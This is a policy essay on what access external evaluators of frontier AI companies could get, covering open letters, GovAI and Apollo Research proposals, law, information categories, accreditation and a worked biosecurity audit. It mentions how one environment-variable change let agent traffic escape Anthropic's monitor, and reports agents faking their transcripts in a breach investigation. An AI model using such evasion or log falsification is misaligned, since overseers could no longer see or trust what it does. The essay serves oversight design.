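On 18 September, six days after Altman's promise, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It welcomes statements by the leaders of five companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, and then sets out what would make the idea credible:

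1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
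4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by causing them to lose their funding.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees doing comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which have since become embedded evaluators or were already seeking the role. They signed in a personal capacity, but have an obvious interest in better terms. Some of the conditions would restrict the evaluators too. A strict reading of the first condition would rule out Accenture, and would also rule out Goodfire if OpenAI pays it for its help.

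On the published terms, OpenAI comes closest to meeting the second condition, with four organisations working on different subjects. It meets part of the third, because Transluce can disclose the limits on its work and reach the board committee, but falls well short of the fifth. Anthropic's agreement with METR grants much more access and has narrower grounds for redaction, at least as the company has described it. However, Anthropic relies heavily on a single evaluator for the broadest questions.

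The letter cites the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and METR and SecureBio were among its early users. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A common format would help readers more than further promises of "deep access", because they could compare two evaluations and see, for example, that only one team had interviewed employees.

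A company could satisfy all these conditions and still ignore the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. This makes the findings harder to ignore, because if an outsider shows that a claim the company used to justify training a model is false, the company has to explain why it is continuing.

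### Trade secrets, job moves and leaks

Anthropic cites public danger and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for not publishing everything. These are reasons to redact a report, but they do not by themselves justify withholding the information from an evaluator who has promised to keep it confidential. To justify that, a company has to argue that the evaluator might disclose the information, deliberately or not.

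METR's work shows how an evaluator could carry knowledge from one company to another. It has a team inside Anthropic and is starting work at OpenAI. It has also attacked both companies' systems for monitoring agents, Anthropic's in March and OpenAI's in October. Anyone who took part in both exercises would know which tricks got past each monitor. That person would be well placed to tell the public which company monitors its agents better, but might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to the other.

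OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period that barred evaluators from taking a job at a rival for six months would do little harm to audits. If it instead barred them from evaluating a rival, METR would have to keep separate teams, and a smaller organisation might be able to work for only one company at a time.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to get at internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR investigated with security consultants and believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near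 misses and increased its spending on security.

The second incident is better evidence for the companies' caution than the first, because a mistake by METR made the attempt possible. It supports controlling where evaluators keep material, as Anthropic does with company laptops, more than limiting what they may see. Findings and notes that METR plans to publish could still be at risk before release, so evaluators need secure systems of their own. They also need to contain the models they test. METR said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking anyone else during its evaluations.

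The most serious accusation of a leak in 2026 is that three safety researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed, gave information to the outside evaluator METR without the company's permission. The three deny it. If the accusation is true, an agreement between OpenAI and METR could not by itself have prevented the leak. If it is false, OpenAI dismissed the researchers over legitimate contacts.

Either way, the case affects what embedded evaluators are likely to hear. An OpenAI employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will think carefully before telling METR about a problem. People on the approved list have some protection, because they can talk to an evaluator without the conversation itself counting as a leak, but the engineer who noticed that a monitor was off may be among those without it.

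## What an access regime for AI audits could require

Every AI company that gave evaluators access in 2026 could have refused. A law could give someone a right to the information and make someone responsible for protecting it. Laws passed so far do this mainly for regulators, and outside auditors mostly get what the company agrees to share.

### What the law already provides

The European Union's AI Act creates the strongest access rights. The European Commission can demand documents and information from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If these don't show whether the company is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the Union as a whole, its AI Office can evaluate the model. It can require access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to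 carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses.

The Act also requires everyone who applies it, including any expert the Commission appoints, to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. An appointed expert therefore has a legal way to obtain the evidence but must keep it confidential.

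An auditor chosen by the company has neither of these under the Act, and depends on the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. GovAI quotes the code's main requirement, that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". To qualify, evaluators must have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code does not define "appropriate" access, so the company first decides what is appropriate, and the AI Office can object only later.

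American states have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not provide for an auditor to read the full text. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

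Illinois comes closest to requiring external safety audits of AI. Its SB 315, also quoted by GovAI, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The company picks the auditor, who checks whether it has met the law's requirements, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) dates from July 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a licence or something similar, each company would still decide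 for itself which evaluators are fit to see its confidential information.

### Sorting the information

An access regime needs categories before it can say who may read what. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort a company's information into four types. They had internal auditors in mind, who report to the company's own board, but the types work for outsiders too:

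- **Structural:** safety policies, organisation charts and rules on who decides what.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, system documentation and the designs of controls.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests.
- **Technical:** model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code and infrastructure.

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters shows why an auditor needs all four. An auditor might learn from a structural document which team is responsible for the filters, and from a procedural one that the filters run on all traffic. With only these two documents, the auditor would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in a technical setting, which engineers could have explained in an interview.

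Gomez and colleagues note that technical information gives better assurance and carries more security risk. This is generally true, but a document's type alone doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. A log that counts filtered messages is technical but nearly harmless, while a procedural document that describes exactly what the filter blocks and allows would help an attacker considerably. Each passage therefore needs a second label stating why the company wants it protected.

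| Type | Usual ground for secrecy | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Seldom any, apart from staff privacy | Publish |
| Procedural | Commercial value; public danger where it shows how to evade a safeguard | Auditors read it on company laptops |
| Operational | Commercial value, staff privacy; public danger for hazardous test results | Auditors read it on site and publish their findings |
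| Technical | Commercial value, customers' privacy; public danger for weights and unrepaired flaws | Auditors query or read it on the company's machines and take no copies |

The label should also carry the name of the person who applied it, as on nuclear Safeguards Information, and an expiry date. Commercial secrets in AI become outdated quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a one-year label would last through about three releases. A company that wanted to keep the label longer could apply again and explain why. Passages protected because disclosure would endanger the public would keep their label for as long as the danger lasted.

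### Choosing the people

Either the government or the company under audit could screen the people who seek access to confidential information. Government clearance takes months, excludes most foreigners and does not cover whether the person also advises a rival company. An AI audit needs it only where the work involves state secrets, for instance when testers examine a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Company screening is much faster, but it lets the company choose which of its critics get access.

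A third possibility is accreditation. A body independent of both auditors and AI companies would examine an auditing organisation's competence, security and finances, and the organisation's staff could then work at any AI company. An accreditor could borrow existing rules from financial auditing. GovAI describes one that requires registered audit firms to disclose in writing, before each engagement and every year after, any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence. Another requires senior audit staff to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client.

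Such rules would exclude some of the people now doing the work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Under US rules for financial audits, an auditor with a spouse on the client's board would not count as independent. Companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judging models.

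Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Curi lists some alternatives, including Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Reviewers from rival labs would understand the confidential material, but they would also have the most to gain from copying it.

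GovAI thinks that excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical, and it is probably right while so few people have the skills to audit AI. Removing individuals from particular audits is more practical. Apollo Research already does this with anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. An accreditor could extend the rule to people whose spouses have such an interest and to people negotiating for a job with the organisation.

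The company would still want some say over which auditors get access. In international nuclear inspections, a state must consent to each inspector. Iran used this power in September 2023 to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which shows how easily a veto over individuals can deprive inspections of expertise. A company should therefore have to give a reason for objecting to someone, such as a past leak or a current job with a rival, and the accreditor should rule on the objection within a few days.

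### Working inside the company

The case for letting auditors work on site rests partly on a small exercise in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its in-house AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to GovAI, changing one environment variable (a setting on the machine where the agent runs) changed that label, and the traffic then escaped monitoring almost entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider querying a finished model would have had no reason to look for it.

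On-site work is also safer for the company than sending the same material off-site. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get workstations in a lockable room at the bank they are examining, with read-only access to its systems. AI auditors could work the same way, with company laptops and a record of every file they open.

If the company reviews the auditors' notes before they leave the building, it can catch trade secrets, but it can also find out which engineer complained about a broken monitor. GovAI mentions escrow as one option. A neutral lawyer could hold the notes, remove anything on the agreed list of secrets and return the rest to the auditors, so that the company never saw who had said what.

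RUSI sorts protective measures into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is a useful way to draft an agreement, because measures tend to lapse when nobody is responsible for them. RUSI's work covers independent evaluators but explicitly excludes government regulators and the police, so a law that sent inspectors into AI companies would need its own security rules.

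### GovAI's seven questions and Apollo Research's claims

GovAI's September 2026 paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions, and its answers are more demanding than the terms of any agreement signed so far.

| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of in-house AI agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
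| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of senior staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | At the company's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If not continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
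| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of a review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time the government |

Some evidence supports the recommendation that auditors stay continuously. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and gave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They estimated that the transcripts omitted about 10 per cent of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques for faking the record, so that the logged commands did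 not match what the agents had done. Auditors on a short visit would probably accept such logs as accurate.

The seven answers would require many staff. Existing organisations mostly lack the people to keep a continuous team at each of five companies, and GovAI accepts repeated shorter reviews as a stopgap. Auditors who stay at a company for a long time also tend to befriend its staff, so the paper suggests that colleagues who do not work at the company periodically review the team's findings.

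Apollo Research's principles, published in the same month, focus on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo would have evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that the developer makes. GovAI instead starts from parts of the company and hopes that evaluators with a wide view will also find "unknown unknowns".

The difference matters for a fault like the missing biological filters. If the company had claimed that its filters ran on every platform, an evaluator using Apollo Research's method would have tested that claim and probably found the gap. The gap would have fallen outside the audit if the company had claimed only that the filters worked on its public chatbot. GovAI's evaluators might have found it in either case, but they might equally have spent the quarter on something else. The company could also ignore a chance finding more easily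 than a disproved claim.

A regime could require the company to list every system on which its models run and to make a claim about each. Auditors would test those claims and reserve part of their time, perhaps a fifth, to investigate anything else that looked odd.

Apollo Research would by default give evaluators access only to the evidence that the company's own staff relied on. GovAI would give them the access that a senior employee doing comparable work could use, whether or not anyone used it, so a company could not limit evaluators' access by avoiding a deep test itself. GovAI adds that evaluators should get anything further they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Both organisations expect the company to justify a refusal.

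### Publication, appeals and penalties

GovAI's quarterly report would include evidence as well as conclusions, and note whether redactions affect them. The company would publish which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out. GovAI also discusses an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would use it when the findings were worst. AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are incompatible with such a clause, and GovAI itself recommends that companies should not be able to block findings.

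Financial auditing offers a gentler way to give companies time to fix problems. When the US board that inspects audit firms criticises a firm's quality controls, it publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. This gives the firm a reason to act quickly. Twelve months would be too long for AI, because the company would have replaced the model by then. A deadline closer to the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives software makers would suit most flaws.

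If the two sides disagree about a redaction, somebody who can read the full text has to rule on it by a short deadline. If the deadline passes without a ruling, a passage withheld as a public danger should stay secret, because nobody can undo publication. A passage withheld only for its commercial value should then be published, because the company can be compensated for lost money and would otherwise gain from dragging out the case.

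Courts can override confidentiality arrangements. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. GovAI worries that companies will share less with auditors if the auditors' papers can be used in lawsuits. A law could protect the auditor's copies and notes from disclosure in court while leaving the company's original records as accessible as they are now. People harmed by a model could still seek the evidence from the company, but not from the auditor.

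Both auditors and companies should face penalties. An auditor who leaks a jailbreak or a pathogen protocol endangers the public, and the felony penalty for wilfully disclosing nuclear Safeguards Information is a reasonable model for punishing such leaks. No new crime is needed to protect commercial secrets, since stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime. Companies would be penalised for hiding a system from the list, obstructing the auditors, or labelling a passage dangerous merely to avoid embarrassment.

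Such rules will have an effect only if the fines are large enough. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for the same company.

Auditors also need some protection. GovAI proposes a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and a contract that preserves whistleblowing rights. A statute could give all auditors these protections at once.

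### The biological safeguards audit under these rules

Suppose that a company claims that its filters against biological misuse run on every platform where people can use the model, that a skilled team cannot find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours, and that very few dangerous conversations get past the filters unnoticed. An accredited organisation sends two security testers, a virologist and a data analyst to check these claims. The company objects to one tester, who is negotiating for a job at a rival, and the accreditor agrees.

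| Record | Type | Who reads it | Where | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on who may switch off a filter | Structural | Anyone | Company's website | All of it |
| Internal definition of biological misuse | Procedural | Whole team | Company laptops | The general approach, without the exact boundary |
| Filter settings for each platform and day | Technical | Analyst | Company laptop | Which platforms lacked a filter, and for how long |
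| Code of the filter | Technical | Testers | Offline machine on site | That the testers examined it |
| Working attack prompts | Operational | Testers | Offline machine on site | How many worked, and how many hours they took |
| The model's hazardous answers | Operational | Virologist | Locked room, with no notes of the content | How much they would help somebody, on a short scale |
| Customers' conversations | Technical | Analyst and virologist, with names removed | On screen, on site | The estimated rate of missed cases, with its margin of error |
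| Interviews with engineers | Operational | Whole team | Private room, with notes in escrow | Facts that the team confirmed elsewhere |

The analyst first compares the company's list of fourteen platforms with records of where the model's computing time went, and finds a fifteenth, on which contractors rate the model's answers. The filter's daily count of messages on that platform is zero for 40 days. This check takes an afternoon. The analyst does not need access to conversations, prompts or code, but does need a record that the company did not assemble for the audit.

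The testers then attack the filters with account bans switched off and find three universal jailbreaks in 200 hours. The virologist reads the resulting answers and judges that two would give a trained biologist real help, while the third contains errors that would ruin the work. The virologist can judge the answers without seeing the prompts, and neither tester needs to see the answers.

The third claim is the hardest. If the analyst draws 300 conversations at random from those the filter let through, and the virologist finds nothing dangerous in any of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. But the filter let through two million conversations that month, so there could still be up to about 20,000 dangerous ones. A better plan is to have a second model rank all the conversations by how suspicious they look, then read the top 300 and a random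 sample to check the ranking. The team would still have to report that it cannot rule out a handful of missed cases.

The company repairs two jailbreaks within a month. It asks the team to leave out the number of successful attacks, on commercial grounds. The adjudicator keeps the figure in, because an attacker would learn little from a bare count beyond the fact that success is possible, and customers could use it to compare companies. After 90 days the third jailbreak still works, so the team reports that one serious weakness remains unfixed, without hinting at the jailbreak's wording.

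Readers thus learn that the first claim was false, that the second was false when the audit began and is still not true, and that the third is plausible but unproven. They also learn how thoroughly the team searched. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares what developers' own reports include and omit with a reporting framework called STREAM. If auditors also followed a common framework, readers could compare results across companies.

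Only one part of this audit would need a government clearance. To learn whether the model's answers would help with a weapon that intelligence agencies have seen someone trying to build, the virologist would have to ask a cleared official at a public institute, who would make the comparison and answer yes or no.

### Where the nuclear and grid comparison breaks down

The biological records above resemble nuclear Safeguards Information fairly closely. Both describe weaknesses in a safeguard, a leak of either would harm third parties, and a few qualified readers can do most of the useful checking. An AI company's other secrets resemble Safeguards Information much less.

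Most of the secrets in an AI audit are commercial. AI companies compete directly, and evidence such as the pace of their research is valuable to rivals. A nuclear operator, by contrast, gains little by learning a rival's patrol routes, and utilities with separate territories seldom compete for the same customers. Banking is a closer parallel, since examiners see every large bank's loans and do not share what they learn with other banks. According to GovAI, US regulators keep examiners permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion, much as the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

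Copying banking outright would be a mistake, however, because an AI regime built that way would reassure the public without telling it what auditors had found. American banks may not reveal the ratings their examiners give them, and examiners do not publish their reports. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors that its depositors did not know about. Examiners with excellent access had found the weaknesses, but neither the bank nor the supervisors fixed them in time.

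Staff also change employers far more often in AI than in nuclear security. GovAI points out that a company's own employees can often go straight to a competitor, so an evaluator bound by a cooling-off period may pose less risk than they do. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so a cooling-off period there might need a statute.

Confidential information can also pass from inspectors to the companies they inspect. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after people it had hired from its regulator's staff helped it learn in advance which of its audits the regulator would inspect. An AI company could similarly learn the questions on its next test by hiring someone from the organisation that audits it. Accredited organisations should expect to change their tests whenever somebody leaves for a company they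 audit.

Access rules for AI audits have to prevent copying of model weights, because a theft may be hard to detect afterwards. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium, so a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and the only sign may be an unusual flow of data in a log. Auditors rarely need a copy, so a ban on taking weights out would hardly limit their work.

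The speed at which AI systems change causes the most trouble for audits. A reactor's cooling system may stay the same for decades, so an inspection remains useful for years. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model goes out of date quickly as new jailbreaks and designs appear, assurance about the surrounding systems lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. This suggests a separate timetable for each part of an audit. The team could repeat its attacks with every major release, use an automatic count to check filter coverage continuously, and review the rules on who may switch off a filter only once a year.

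The speed of AI development also undermines the legal process for resolving access disputes. The dispute over security documents at the Catawba plant lasted well over a year, which was tolerable because the reactor would still be there when it ended. An AI company might release four models in that time. An appeal that takes longer than the life of the model is not worth having, so deadlines and defaults matter more in an AI regime than in the nuclear rules.

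### Who should have the last word

An access regime needs a body to accredit auditors, rule on refused access and settle disputes over redactions. The audited company is the wrong choice for all three, and a committee of its board is only somewhat better. A government agency has legal authority and, unlike an auditor, does not depend on the company to invite it back.

The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but its recent history is discouraging. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said that officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and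 the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three senior officials from the US AI testing centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited months earlier to help manage the centre. The White House did not immediately comment.

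Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Defenders told ABC News that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and about a seventh of what METR raised in commitments in six months. Both sides may be right, since an office can gain influence over companies while losing its independence from politicians.

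That trade-off might be acceptable for testing models, but it is not acceptable for ruling on what auditors may publish. An administration that Curi describes as favouring industry self-policing would have a reason to suppress a finding that self-policing had failed. A later administration hostile to a particular company might prefer to publish that company's secrets. Europe has a milder form of the problem. The Commission both promotes and regulates the AI industry, but companies can challenge its fines in the EU's courts.

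Dividing the powers among separate bodies would limit the harm that any one of them could do if captured. A standards board could accredit auditors. A compulsory levy on AI companies could fund the board, so that neither donors nor the audited company controlled its budget. The US board that oversees financial auditors is funded by a similar levy, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and can remove them. Members of an AI board would be better protected if they served fixed terms and could be removed only for misconduct, if the courts allowed this.

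Disputes could go to a small panel of adjudicators with technical staff, and then to a judge who can read the disputed passages in private. In the Catawba nuclear case, the NRC's licensing board twice granted a critic access to documents, and the NRC's commissioners reversed it both times. The second appeal should therefore go to somebody outside the agency whose policy is in question.

The testing centre would then have a narrower role, so its loyalties would matter less. It could send its own experts to look at evidence that an auditor had found troubling, and advise the panel on whether a passage would help somebody build a weapon. It could stop publication on its own only if the information was properly classified. Even then, the auditor could disclose that the government had removed something and ask a court to review the decision.
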